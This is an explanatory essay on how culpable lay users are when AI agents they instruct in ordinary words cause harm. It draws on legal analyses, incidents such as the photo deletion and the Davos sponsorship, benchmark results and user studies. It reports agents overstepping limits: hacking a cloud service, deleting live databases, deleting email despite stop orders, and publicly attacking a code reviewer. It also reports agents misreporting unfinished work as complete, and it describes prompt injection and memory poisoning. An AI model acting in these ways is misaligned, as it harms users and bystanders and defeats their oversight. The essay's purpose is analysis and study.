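# User responsibility for AI agents instructed in ordinary language

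## The question and the kinds of responsibility involved

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program that generates text, to plan a series of steps, then carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment card or a computer's command line. People instruct agents by typing requests in ordinary words. An agent can send messages, spend money or delete files in response to a single sentence. Some of this work used to require a trained person at a control panel, but the person typing the request may have no training. The question is whether that person, if things go wrong, deserves more or less blame than a trained operator of a conventional tool would. This is a question of culpability, the degree to which a person deserves blame given what they intended, knew and could control.

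A small case shows the difficulty. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by the company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, which dev.ua reported, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he gave it. The agent then deleted a folder holding roughly 15 years of family photographs, according to his allegation as the AI Incident Database records it, though he later got the files back with help from Apple. In a screenshot that Futurism quoted, the agent's message traced the loss to "rm -rf", a command that removes a folder and everything inside it. Davidov had typed no such command, and nothing in his request required him to know that it existed. A systems administrator who ran it on the wrong folder would have few excuses. (Davidov may be no novice himself, since Futurism calls him a developer, but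 anybody could have typed the same request.)

### The people and the software

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on what an AI agent is but identifies the features that matter for liability. An agent works with little human intervention between instruction and outcome. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks and chooses how to do them. It also changes things in the world, for example by sending an email, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on.

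A natural language instruction is a request to an agent in ordinary words rather than code, fixed commands or physical controls. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the move to AI agents as a change from using tools to delegating outcomes. Older automation could also act on a person's behalf, but it followed fixed workflows. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people give an agent discretion along with the task, because a request such as "fix a piece of code" leaves open how to fix it. An instruction is underspecified when the choices it leaves open matter to the result. Most everyday requests are underspecified to some extent, including those people make of one another.

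The user is whoever instructs the agent. A lay user has no training or professional duty relating to the agent or the task, so whether someone is a lay user depends on the task. A surgeon who asks an agent to book a holiday is a lay user, but an accountant who asks one to prepare a client's tax return is not. A trained operator has learned to run a tool with specified controls and limits, and often holds a licence to do so.

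The provider is the company that builds or sells the agent. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an agent in its own work, such as a shop whose agent handles refunds. Under the British regulator's guidance for such firms, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The EU's AI Act excludes private individuals from the deployer category when their use is personal and non-professional. IMDA's group briefly considered calling the private individual in its worked example a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but generally preferred to keep her as a user.

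Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts for someone else, as an estate agent acts for a landlord. Software is not an agent in that sense. An article in Solicitors Journal explains that software has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or pay damages, and liability for what it does must fall on a person or a company.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A guest sits on a chair with a hidden crack, and the chair breaks. The guest is causally responsible, because the chair would not have broken otherwise, but nobody would blame them. Moral responsibility here means deserving blame, as the guest would if the host had pointed out the crack and the guest had rocked on the chair anyway. Philosophers disagree about what makes blame fitting, but most accounts involve some mixture of knowledge, control and attitude.

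Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns the compensation a court can order for a loss or the punishment it can order for a crime. It only partly overlaps with moral blame. Someone who forgets a close friend's wedding may deserve reproach without being legally liable, and a manufacturer may owe a great deal in compensation even if it was careful. Lawyers grade liability largely by the person's state of mind.

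Intention is at the top of the scale, as when a boy throws a stone at a window because he wants to break it. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason. For example, a driver who knows that the brakes are failing but still drives down a steep hill into town accepts the risk of a crash without wanting one.

Negligence does not require such awareness. A cook who leaves a pan of hot oil on the stove to answer the telephone can be negligent without ever thinking of fire, because a reasonable person would have thought of it. In common law countries, as IMDA sets out, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. The standard is the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances, and how far it should be relaxed for people without training is disputed.

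Under strict liability, a person can be liable without being at fault. The maker of a kettle with a defective switch may have to compensate the person it burns even if the factory took every sensible precaution. An older form comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some of IMDA's group thought the escape of something dangerous from a person's land was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. Solicitors Journal reports a comparison with animals. Owners of domestic animals are typically liable only if they were at fault or knew of the danger, while keepers of wild animals may be liable regardless. A highly autonomous agent with broad permissions (access or authority granted in advance, such as a login or a spending limit) might be closer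 to a wild animal.

Finally, one person can be liable for another's acts. If a pizza shop's driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery, the shop may have to pay, however well it chose and trained the driver. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and they disagree about whether it applies to AI agents. In July 2026 a group of English practitioners and academics published a non-binding statement of the law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Shoosmiths, in *New tech old law part 2*, interprets the statement to mean that an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool cannot itself be liable, but can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool negligently. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, work from US law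 and assume the opposite, that a person or company that delegates to an AI agent exercises enough control to be vicariously liable for it. They also discuss negligent selection and supervision, where the delegating party is itself at fault.

Davidov's request was one of the causes of the deletion, but nobody suggests that he intended it. It is harder to say whether he was careless. He answered an approval prompt, a message in which an agent asks the user to confirm a step, but he says the step he confirmed was not the one that caused the deletion.

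### One loss, several parties

Several people can be at fault for a single loss. If two cars collide because one driver was speeding and the other pulled out without looking, courts in many countries divide the loss between them in proportion to their fault, a method known as comparative fault. When an AI agent causes a loss, more parties could be at fault. IMDA lists the developer of the language model, the suppliers of tools and platforms, the company that assembles the agent, the deployer and the end user. A third party that suffers the loss may also have contributed to it.

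Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes an example from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would divide the loss in such cases. Whoever built or supplied a system that could commit its user to large payments, without a spending cap or a confirmation step, may be liable, and a user who knowingly granted blanket authority to pay or sign contracts may bear part of the loss too. Yao complains that public debate tends instead to put the whole loss either on the user, by treating the agent as a mere tool, or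 on the company, by treating it as a product.

A proposal in *Delegation Rights* (2026) is more favourable to the user and does not list vague instructions among the things the account holder would be responsible for. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the scope of the user's authorisation, and the platform on which the agent acts would be responsible for negligent security. The account holder would be responsible for giving fraudulent instructions, authorising malicious software on purpose, using a compliant agent to break the law, and knowingly overriding required warnings.

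Neither scheme settles how much blame the user deserves, because blame, unlike a loss, doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to the whole. If two people both leave a farm gate open, each may deserve as much blame as someone who did it alone. A court might reduce what Heyneman owes because the provider should have built in a spending cap, but that wouldn't make his instruction any more careful.

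Another worry is that none of the parties may turn out to be responsible for a harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harms that no one can fairly be held responsible for. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do, and a court cannot hold the agent itself to account. IMDA's group raised a similar problem when it considered that harm might happen even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care.

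### The trained operator

Users of AI agents are usually compared with people such as crane operators or lorry drivers. In Britain a person needs a separate category of licence before driving a lorry of more than 3.5 tonnes, and most professional lorry drivers must complete 35 hours of further training every five years. Most crane operators on US construction sites need certification before they start work, and their employers must also assess them on the equipment they will use.

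A crane also comes with documents. Its load chart gives the greatest weight it can lift at each boom length and distance from its base, and its manual explains what every lever does. Moving a lever the same way under the same conditions has the same effect each time. An operator who lifts more than the chart allows has therefore chosen to do so, with the means to know the danger. If the crane collapses under a load well inside the chart, suspicion shifts to the manufacturer, the maintenance crew or the ground beneath. Training therefore makes accidents less likely and also takes away the operator's excuses when one happens.

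Agents are harder to predict, understand and control than a crane. The UK taskforce's draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the phrase was meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and the user's limited ability to control the output. Gabison and Xian note that a language model's behaviour can vary from one trial to the next even when the prompt keeps the same meaning, so a user learns less from practice than a crane operator does.

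The baseline of a trained operator using a predictable tool is somewhat idealised, since lorries skid and experienced operators misread charts. It also combines training and predictability, which don't always occur together. Many people use a chainsaw without a lesson, although its controls are stable, and a software engineer with years of practice can still see an agent do something that nobody expected. If a lay user is more or less culpable than a crane operator, either factor might be the reason, and one might increase culpability while the other reduces it.

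### Two opposed intuitions

People tend to feel conflicted about these cases, and their judgment depends partly on whether they focus on the step that did the harm or the earlier decision to delegate.

The lay user seems less culpable than the operator if we consider only the step that caused the harm. The operator moved the lever, whereas the agent, not the user, took the steps that deleted the photographs and bought the sponsorship. In Yao's terms, the user controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how". Nobody taught the user the risks, either. The user had no examination to pass and no load chart to consult, and the text box looks the same whether the next request is trivial or ruinous. The product's maker may well have marketed it to the general public. Gabison and Xian add that users may be badly placed to recognise a defect in an agent, and may be unable to change how it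 works even if they do.

In IMDA's worked example, Alice, an ordinary consumer, tells her agent with every new task to ask before any sensitive or high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it, leaking strangers' personal data. The agent recognised in its written reasoning that the step was high-impact, but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. It is hard to see what else she should have done, except stay up to watch the agent, and an agent that needs constant watching is of little use to her. It seems plainly unfair to blame her as one would blame an operator who ignored the chart.

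The same user can seem more culpable when we consider the decision to delegate. A written instruction states a purpose, whereas a lever can be moved by accident and its movement reveals little about what the operator wanted. Krook stresses the importance of the prompt once an agent acts on someone's behalf, because the prompt sets the goals, tasks and limits. A user who asks for a result without mentioning limits leaves a record of what mattered to them and, perhaps, of what did not.

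The user also chose to hand over power that they did not understand. Someone who takes a lorry onto the road without learning to drive cannot plead ignorance of the brakes, because the wrong was driving in ignorance. Unlike a trained operator, the lay user skipped the work of learning, and often had safer options, such as doing the job by hand, giving the agent a copy of the files, setting a low spending limit, or asking for a plan first. Some of IMDA's group argued that because agents are already known to behave unpredictably, everyone who develops, deploys or uses them might be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. Others feared that moving liability away from users would give them less reason to be careful. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent the duty to shield its user from harm, but still leaves the user "the final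 responsibility for using the entire chain of service". On this view, the strangers whose data leaked, who never agreed to anything, have a grievance against Alice as well as the companies, because she was the one who wanted a place in the class.

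## How a sentence becomes an agent's action

Alice asked her agent for a place in a class, and it leaked strangers' data. She made only a few of the many choices between her request and the leak. How much of the leak is her doing depends partly on who made the other choices and on whether any record shows who made them.

### From the request to the result

Yao gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". The user has chosen a purpose, a rough date and a rule for picking among flights, but not an airport, a luggage allowance or a maximum stopover. This stage usually leaves a good record, since most systems store the exact words and the time.

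The language model then interprets the words. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest fare or the lowest total after baggage fees. The model settles on one meaning, which the user did not pick and the provider influenced only indirectly, through training. There may be no record of this choice. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but an agent's owner can sometimes hide it from the chat. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that owners can do this in OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent. An investigator may have to infer the model's interpretation from what the agent did next.

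The model also reads more than the user's sentence. The program that connects it to its tools, which developers call a harness, adds standing instructions and stored information. OpenClaw keeps these in text files that hold the agent's persona, its operating rules, notes on its tools and a profile of the user. It gives them to the model again on every turn. OpenClaw's developers write some of this material, and the user supplies some during setup. The agent can also edit the files, including its own operating instructions. If a note from March records that the user likes morning flights, the agent may pay extra for one in October. Unless somebody keeps old versions of the files, they show only what the agent is working from now.

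Next the agent divides the goal into smaller steps, such as finding the conference dates, searching several airlines and paying. The agent chooses these steps, and a log of its plan may include them. It then turns each step into a tool call, which is a command to another program with specific values filled in. A booking system needs a card number, an airport and an exact date rather than "next week", so by this point the agent has filled any gaps the user left. A log of tool calls is often the best evidence of what happened, because it contains the exact values.

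Permissions determine which tool calls can succeed. The user grants them in advance, often by connecting an account, or accepts the provider's defaults. These defaults can be very broad. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw running on a personal computer has default access to all the files, login details and services on the machine. The settings show what the user allowed, but not whether the user thought about it.

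An approval prompt gives the user one more choice. The provider decides which steps trigger a prompt, and users can often relax these checks or turn them off. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can require approval for technical steps such as running commands, but questions whether such checks also catch steps that matter legally, such as a large financial commitment. A log can show the prompt and the user's click, but not whether the user read the prompt.

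The result often appears in records kept by others too, such as the airline's booking system. Those records are worth checking because, in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. The agent also reads each result and may change its plan, so one request can lead to many rounds of tool calls. Some agents act without a new request. By default, OpenClaw starts its agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

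Yao wants developers and deployers to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. But, as Yao acknowledges, the company most likely to face a claim also controls the main evidence.

### The same task by form, program and sentence

The traveller could have booked the flight on an airline's website or, with some skill, written a program to do it. The three methods require the traveller to make different decisions.

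| Choice | Web form | Written program | Sentence to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airports and date | The buyer must enter them | The programmer must give values or a rule for finding them | Optional, since the agent can look them up or guess |
| Which flight | The buyer picks one from a list | The programmer must write a rule for ranking flights | A word such as "cheapest" is enough, and even that is optional |
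| Highest price | Optional, but the buyer sees the price before paying | Optional | Optional |
| Decision to pay | The buyer presses a button | The programmer writes a payment step | Implied by "book" |

The designer of a form decides which choices the buyer can't skip, because the form won't continue while a required box is empty. A programmer has to specify every step precisely but can still use poor judgment, or forget to set a price limit. However, the programmer can read the program through and test it before it spends any money.

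A user has to decide almost nothing to write an instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a minimum for safe action from an American standard for access control: the action, the object it affects and the environment where it takes place. Someone who types "Delete the old one" has specified only the action, whereas someone who clicks the delete button beside a file has usually specified all three, because the file and its folder are on the screen.

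Sentences also have an advantage over forms because they can state a purpose. An agent that knows about the conference might notice that a ticket is for the wrong week, whereas a booking form would accept the order without warning.

### What instructions leave out

Underspecified instructions have roughly four kinds of gaps. Some instructions lack a limit. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a reasonable flight", which doesn't include a budget. Others contain ambiguous words, such as "the team" in a company that has several. Others leave out common sense, the things people expect anybody to know. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user surely wants to keep current projects and files with no backup. Others lack a fact, such as where a file is stored.

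When an instruction leaves out a limit, an agent can do serious damage. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. The instruction did not confine it to that environment, and the agent deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

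The kinds of gap overlap, but they differ in who could have filled them. An agent can often find a missing fact itself, and any sensible person could supply the common sense, but often only the user knows the budget. Leaving out the budget therefore seems more like the user's own omission than not saying to keep the family photographs during a tidy-up.

### Whether agents ask or guess

Researchers test agents on such gaps by taking a complete task and removing or blurring part of it. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from tasks that leading models could complete at least in part. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete version. It managed 60.5% of the tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. When it could put questions to a simulated user, it recovered to 73.7% and 80.6%. (Pu and colleagues suggest that recovery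 was greater with two gaps because the user had more to tell.)

An agent that acts on a vague instruction can do damage as well as fail at the task. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 harmless prompts for 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of code, and made most of them vague in some way. They turned off the agents' requests for approval, then compared the system before and after each run. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. The range was 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which the agent held back.

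Vagueness about the object did the most harm. When the prompt named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. The stakes made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% of those where it could spread through a shared or live system, though a careful person would slow down in the second situation. These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use, since many users keep approval prompts on and two of the three models were small and cheap.

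*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that separates the effect of missing limits from that of other gaps in instructions. Each of 48 tasks was written in seven versions, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, giving 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the limits in 98.7%. With no stated goal, they finished in only 13.8%. With no stated limits, they finished about as often as with complete instructions (77.5%) but respected the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both.

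Nobody had told the agents in this last group the rules, and Huang and colleagues had stocked the environment with forbidden tools. The 4.7% therefore shows how rarely an agent keeps to an unstated rule by luck, and is little evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Even so, a user will notice a missing goal, because the agent tends to get stuck, but may not notice missing limits until later, because the agent tends to finish the task.

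Common sense is harder to test, because the experimenter has to decide what everyone would expect. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had reviewers agree on the unstated requirements in 205 simulated scenarios, and made sure that an agent could discover them by looking around. In a deletion task, for example, the agent might need to check whether a backup exists. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Agents probably do better on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

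An agent's safeguards can also miss harm that follows from an innocent request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a task in two versions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused when the instruction openly asked for the harmful act, but complied when the instruction was innocent and the harm became apparent only during the work. In the second version, the user has given no sign of bad intent and may not know that the task will cause harm.

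Agents could avoid many of these mistakes by asking, but how often they asked in Ji and colleagues' tests varied from 1.7% of runs to 44.5%. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another. Huang and colleagues found that agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, while agents in the other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. The agents seldom asked about limits. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if users had fully answered every question they asked, the agents would have respected missing or ambiguous limits only about 30% of the time.

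It is unclear whether users do better to omit a detail or mention it vaguely. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas an omission could alert them to the gap. Huang and colleagues found that omissions did more harm than ambiguity, but their agents never received answers to questions. When the researchers estimated the effect of answers, agents with a missing goal succeeded more often than those with an ambiguous one (36.6% against 31.6%), though omitting a limit remained far worse than stating it ambiguously.

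Providers can train agents to ask clarifying questions. The agent trained this way in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It also judged correctly whether a question was necessary in about 84% of all cases, including those where the instruction was already clear. Questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and Pu and colleagues thought GPT-5.2 asked too many. Still, whether an agent guesses depends partly on how it was built, and a lay user has little influence over that.

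### The Davos sponsorship

*AI agents* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of the March 2026 New York Times report on Sebastian Heyneman, gives enough detail to trace his case through most of the stages. One January evening before bed, he asked an agent on the platform Tasklet to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. The agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them. The 24,000-franc sponsorship resulted from a long conversation with the Swiss businessman.

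Heyneman chose the goal and the software, and he let the agent send messages while he slept. The reports describe no other choices by him. The agent chose the contacts, wrote the messages and accepted the terms. Heyneman learned of the sponsorship when he woke up. Neither The Star nor CBS News mentions an approval prompt or describes the agent's standing instructions, so part of the sequence is unknown.

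The permission to send messages was probably the one that mattered. An agent can promise somebody else's money without a credit card, so a spending limit on the card might have changed nothing. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, suggested letting the agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to ask before sending one, which would have helped.

The Star reports that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions, while in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Lee explains that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither outlet quotes the prompt, and the right explanation depends on its wording. If Heyneman wrote that he would pay nothing, the agent disregarded a clear limit. If he wrote that he had no budget but wanted a slot at any cost, his instructions conflicted. If he did not mention money, he left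 out a limit, although most people would expect a human assistant to know not to commit their employer to $31,000 overnight. Whether the promise legally bound him is a separate question.

### Small requests with large effects

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. The researchers looked for what could go wrong and did not measure how often it would.

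One researcher emailed an agent a secret, a made-up password, and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and it looked for alternatives until it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it described as a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when the agent checked with her. It then wiped its local email setup, which had taken a long time to install, but the email was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

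Here the agent asked before taking a drastic step and described the step as drastic. But the researcher who approved it was not the agent's owner and had little to lose. The person who had to reinstall the email setup knew nothing about the request.

In another test, a researcher asked the same agent to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources but left the two programs running. The second request, unlike the first, had no stopping point. A user who knows how computers work might have thought to add one, but a lay user would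 probably take "watch this file" to mean a small task that ends with the conversation.

### Bad instructions, bad readings and outside text

An agent can cause harm because its instruction was bad, because it misread a good one, or because outside text that it read interfered. An instruction may be bad because it asks for something harmful or because it omits a limit that only the user could have known. The evidence is then in the prompt, and the user is the natural person to question. Alice, by contrast, had told her agent to ask before any high-impact step, and it went ahead without asking, so the fault lies in how the agent carried out a sensible instruction.

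Outside text can interfere with a user's request because an agent reads web pages, emails and messages as it works. The model receives all of it, along with the request, as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that the model therefore has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by placing commands where the agent will read them, a technique known as prompt injection. This can happen even when the user's own instruction is good. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder whom CBS News interviewed, imagines a shopper's agent landing on a fake website that has an instruction in large letters to paste in the credit card number.

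Yao proposes four questions about the log that can help separate these cases. Did a person set an overall goal? Do the agent's subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the permissions granted? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation? If nothing connects the goal to the harmful step, the instruction is less likely to have caused it, and an investigator should look at what else the agent read.

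The material an agent read may no longer exist in the same form. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, someone other than the agent's owner planted a "constitution" in its memory as a link to a document that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent unprompted. A log that stored only the link would not show what the document contained when either agent read it.

The causes can also combine. A vague request is easier for an agent to misread, and it gives the agent less reason to reject a stranger's suggestion. Heyneman's agent may have agreed to the sponsorship partly because the businessman was persuasive. Nothing in the reports suggests that he tricked it, but he was free to name a price and the agent could accept it.

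## What users understand about the agents they instruct

A user can fill a gap in an instruction only if they know the gap matters. Heyneman could have told his agent not to agree to any payment, but he had little reason to unless he realised it could agree to one. Such ignorance might excuse a user or might itself be careless, depending on its cause. Research on what people believe about agents consists mainly of small studies of beginners, simulations with nothing at stake, and large datasets about programmers.

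### Misjudging what an agent can do

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk. They used Manus or OpenAI's Operator (since merged into ChatGPT), both of which can control a web browser. Most of them used chatbots frequently, but many didn't know what an agent could do, how much detail it needed or what their own role was while it worked.

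Participants both underestimated and overestimated the agent. One expected to have to supply source material for the slides, and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Others typed only the first step of a task, meaning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Operator has a "Take Over" function that hands the browser to the user, for example to sign in to an account. When prompted to use it, one participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

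Many participants also did not notice when an agent had failed. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, so people guessed at the cause, and some blamed their computer or their own ignorance. Participants still rated both agents' usability quite highly, with averages between 70 and 91 out of 100 depending on the task and agent. Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks they knew the agents could do, and they expect the same problems to be worse when more is at stake.

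Overestimating an agent leads to different accidents than underestimating it. Users who overestimate an agent may leave it unsupervised on a task it can't do, while those who underestimate it may not think to forbid actions, such as signing contracts, that they don't realize it can take. The label "AI agent" gives users little help in judging what a product can do. Shome and colleagues reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and found that some operate other programs on the user's behalf, while others mostly make recommendations. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes how to communicate an agent's abilities to users as a matter for future research, so lay users who misunderstand an agent may never have had a good chance to learn what it can do.

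However, many of Shome and colleagues' participants knew they couldn't predict what the agent would do. They hesitated over their first prompt because they feared it would set off a lot of unwanted work, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling". A user who feels they are gambling can't claim they were certain nothing would go wrong, even if they had no idea what might.

### Expecting an agent to know the limits

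People rarely tell a human assistant not to spend a month's salary on a hotel. One of Shome and colleagues' participants noticed how leaving such limits unstated fails with an agent: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another was annoyed that an agent planning a holiday hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two.

Expert users also leave limits out of their instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent mishaps. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have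 belonged to a colleague. Since the log is internal, these users were probably Anthropic employees, who should know the agent about as well as anyone. They may have expected it to understand "old" and "my" as a coworker would.

Users have some reason to expect an agent to fill in what they leave out, because agents often guess correctly. Each correct guess gives the user another reason to leave things out, and the user may learn how unreliable the guesses are only when one goes badly wrong.

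Some limits are also too obscure for anyone to state. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents in which people's dealings with agents went wrong, describes a coding agent built on OpenClaw that submitted a change to a software project. The project's maintainer rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. A careful user might have required approval before any public post, but hardly anyone would think to write "do not attack the reviewers".

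It is hard to tell from an instruction alone what the user believed. A user who leaves out a budget may have assumed that the agent would be sensible, may not have thought about money at all, or may not have cared. These states of mind seem to deserve different amounts of blame, but the prompt is the same in each case, and none of these studies measured how common each is. Asking the user after a loss doesn't settle the question, because by then they have a reason to remember trusting the agent rather than not caring.

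### Misunderstanding permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether to let the assistant share certain data to carry out a request, and five included data that the request didn't require. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them wary. Every permission question also included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

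Even so, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They were cautious about data that sounded sensitive, withholding social security numbers about 46% of the time when the task needed them. But they shared the name of a workplace chat space in 89% of the cases where the task didn't need it, perhaps because they weren't sure what it was for. The researchers decided which data each task needed, and some participants may reasonably have disagreed, or not minded sharing such mundane data.

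*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied actions as well as data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked them about.

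The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second group's rules determined which actions its members saw, and Yan added some participants to that group without random assignment. Not every approval was a mistake, either. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would regard as helpful, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. But about a third let it read their bank transactions, although the task didn't require it. Participants reported a high degree of control whichever system they used, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a user actually has control.

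Users can also confuse an instruction with a permission. Yan recounts the case of an AI safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text that the model had to interpret. If the agent had lacked the power to delete messages, it couldn't have deleted them however the model interpreted her words. Both methods look like setting a limit, but giving an instruction works less well and comes more naturally to someone typing into a text box.

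Users may not learn what software can access by asking it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts that My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, told a user it didn't have access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Even users who understand permissions well may have few good options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, an AI filter that the user can't always control.

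### Mistaking fluent language for competence

People might also trust an agent because it writes well, though the best-known experiment on this tested question answering. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations the models had written, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and participants mostly overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

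Participants could barely tell the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they trusted a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

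Participants trusted an answer less when the explanation began with "I am not sure", and their estimates became more accurate when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. Much of the error therefore came from how the models presented their answers, which providers can change. Better presentation would not remove all of the error, because models themselves are often overconfident. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still more confident than accurate on average, especially on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

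These results don't transfer directly to agents. Steyvers and colleagues used older models and deliberately included many questions that were hard for them, and participants had only the text to judge from. A person using an agent can often check a receipt, a calendar or a folder. But an agent may do damage before its user reads anything, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Shome and colleagues make a similar point about prompts: after a bad one, a chatbot user needs another turn, but an agent may start a long series of steps, some of them irreversible.

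Their own study offers mixed evidence about agents. Participants often praised the amount of detail in the results, and one called them "very comprehensive and thorough". But another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist, and several didn't trust the agents with passwords or bookings. An agent's fluency probably misleads users most when the agent reports on work they can't see or wouldn't understand, as with the "Setup Complete!" message in Shapira and colleagues' test.

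### How approval prompts fail

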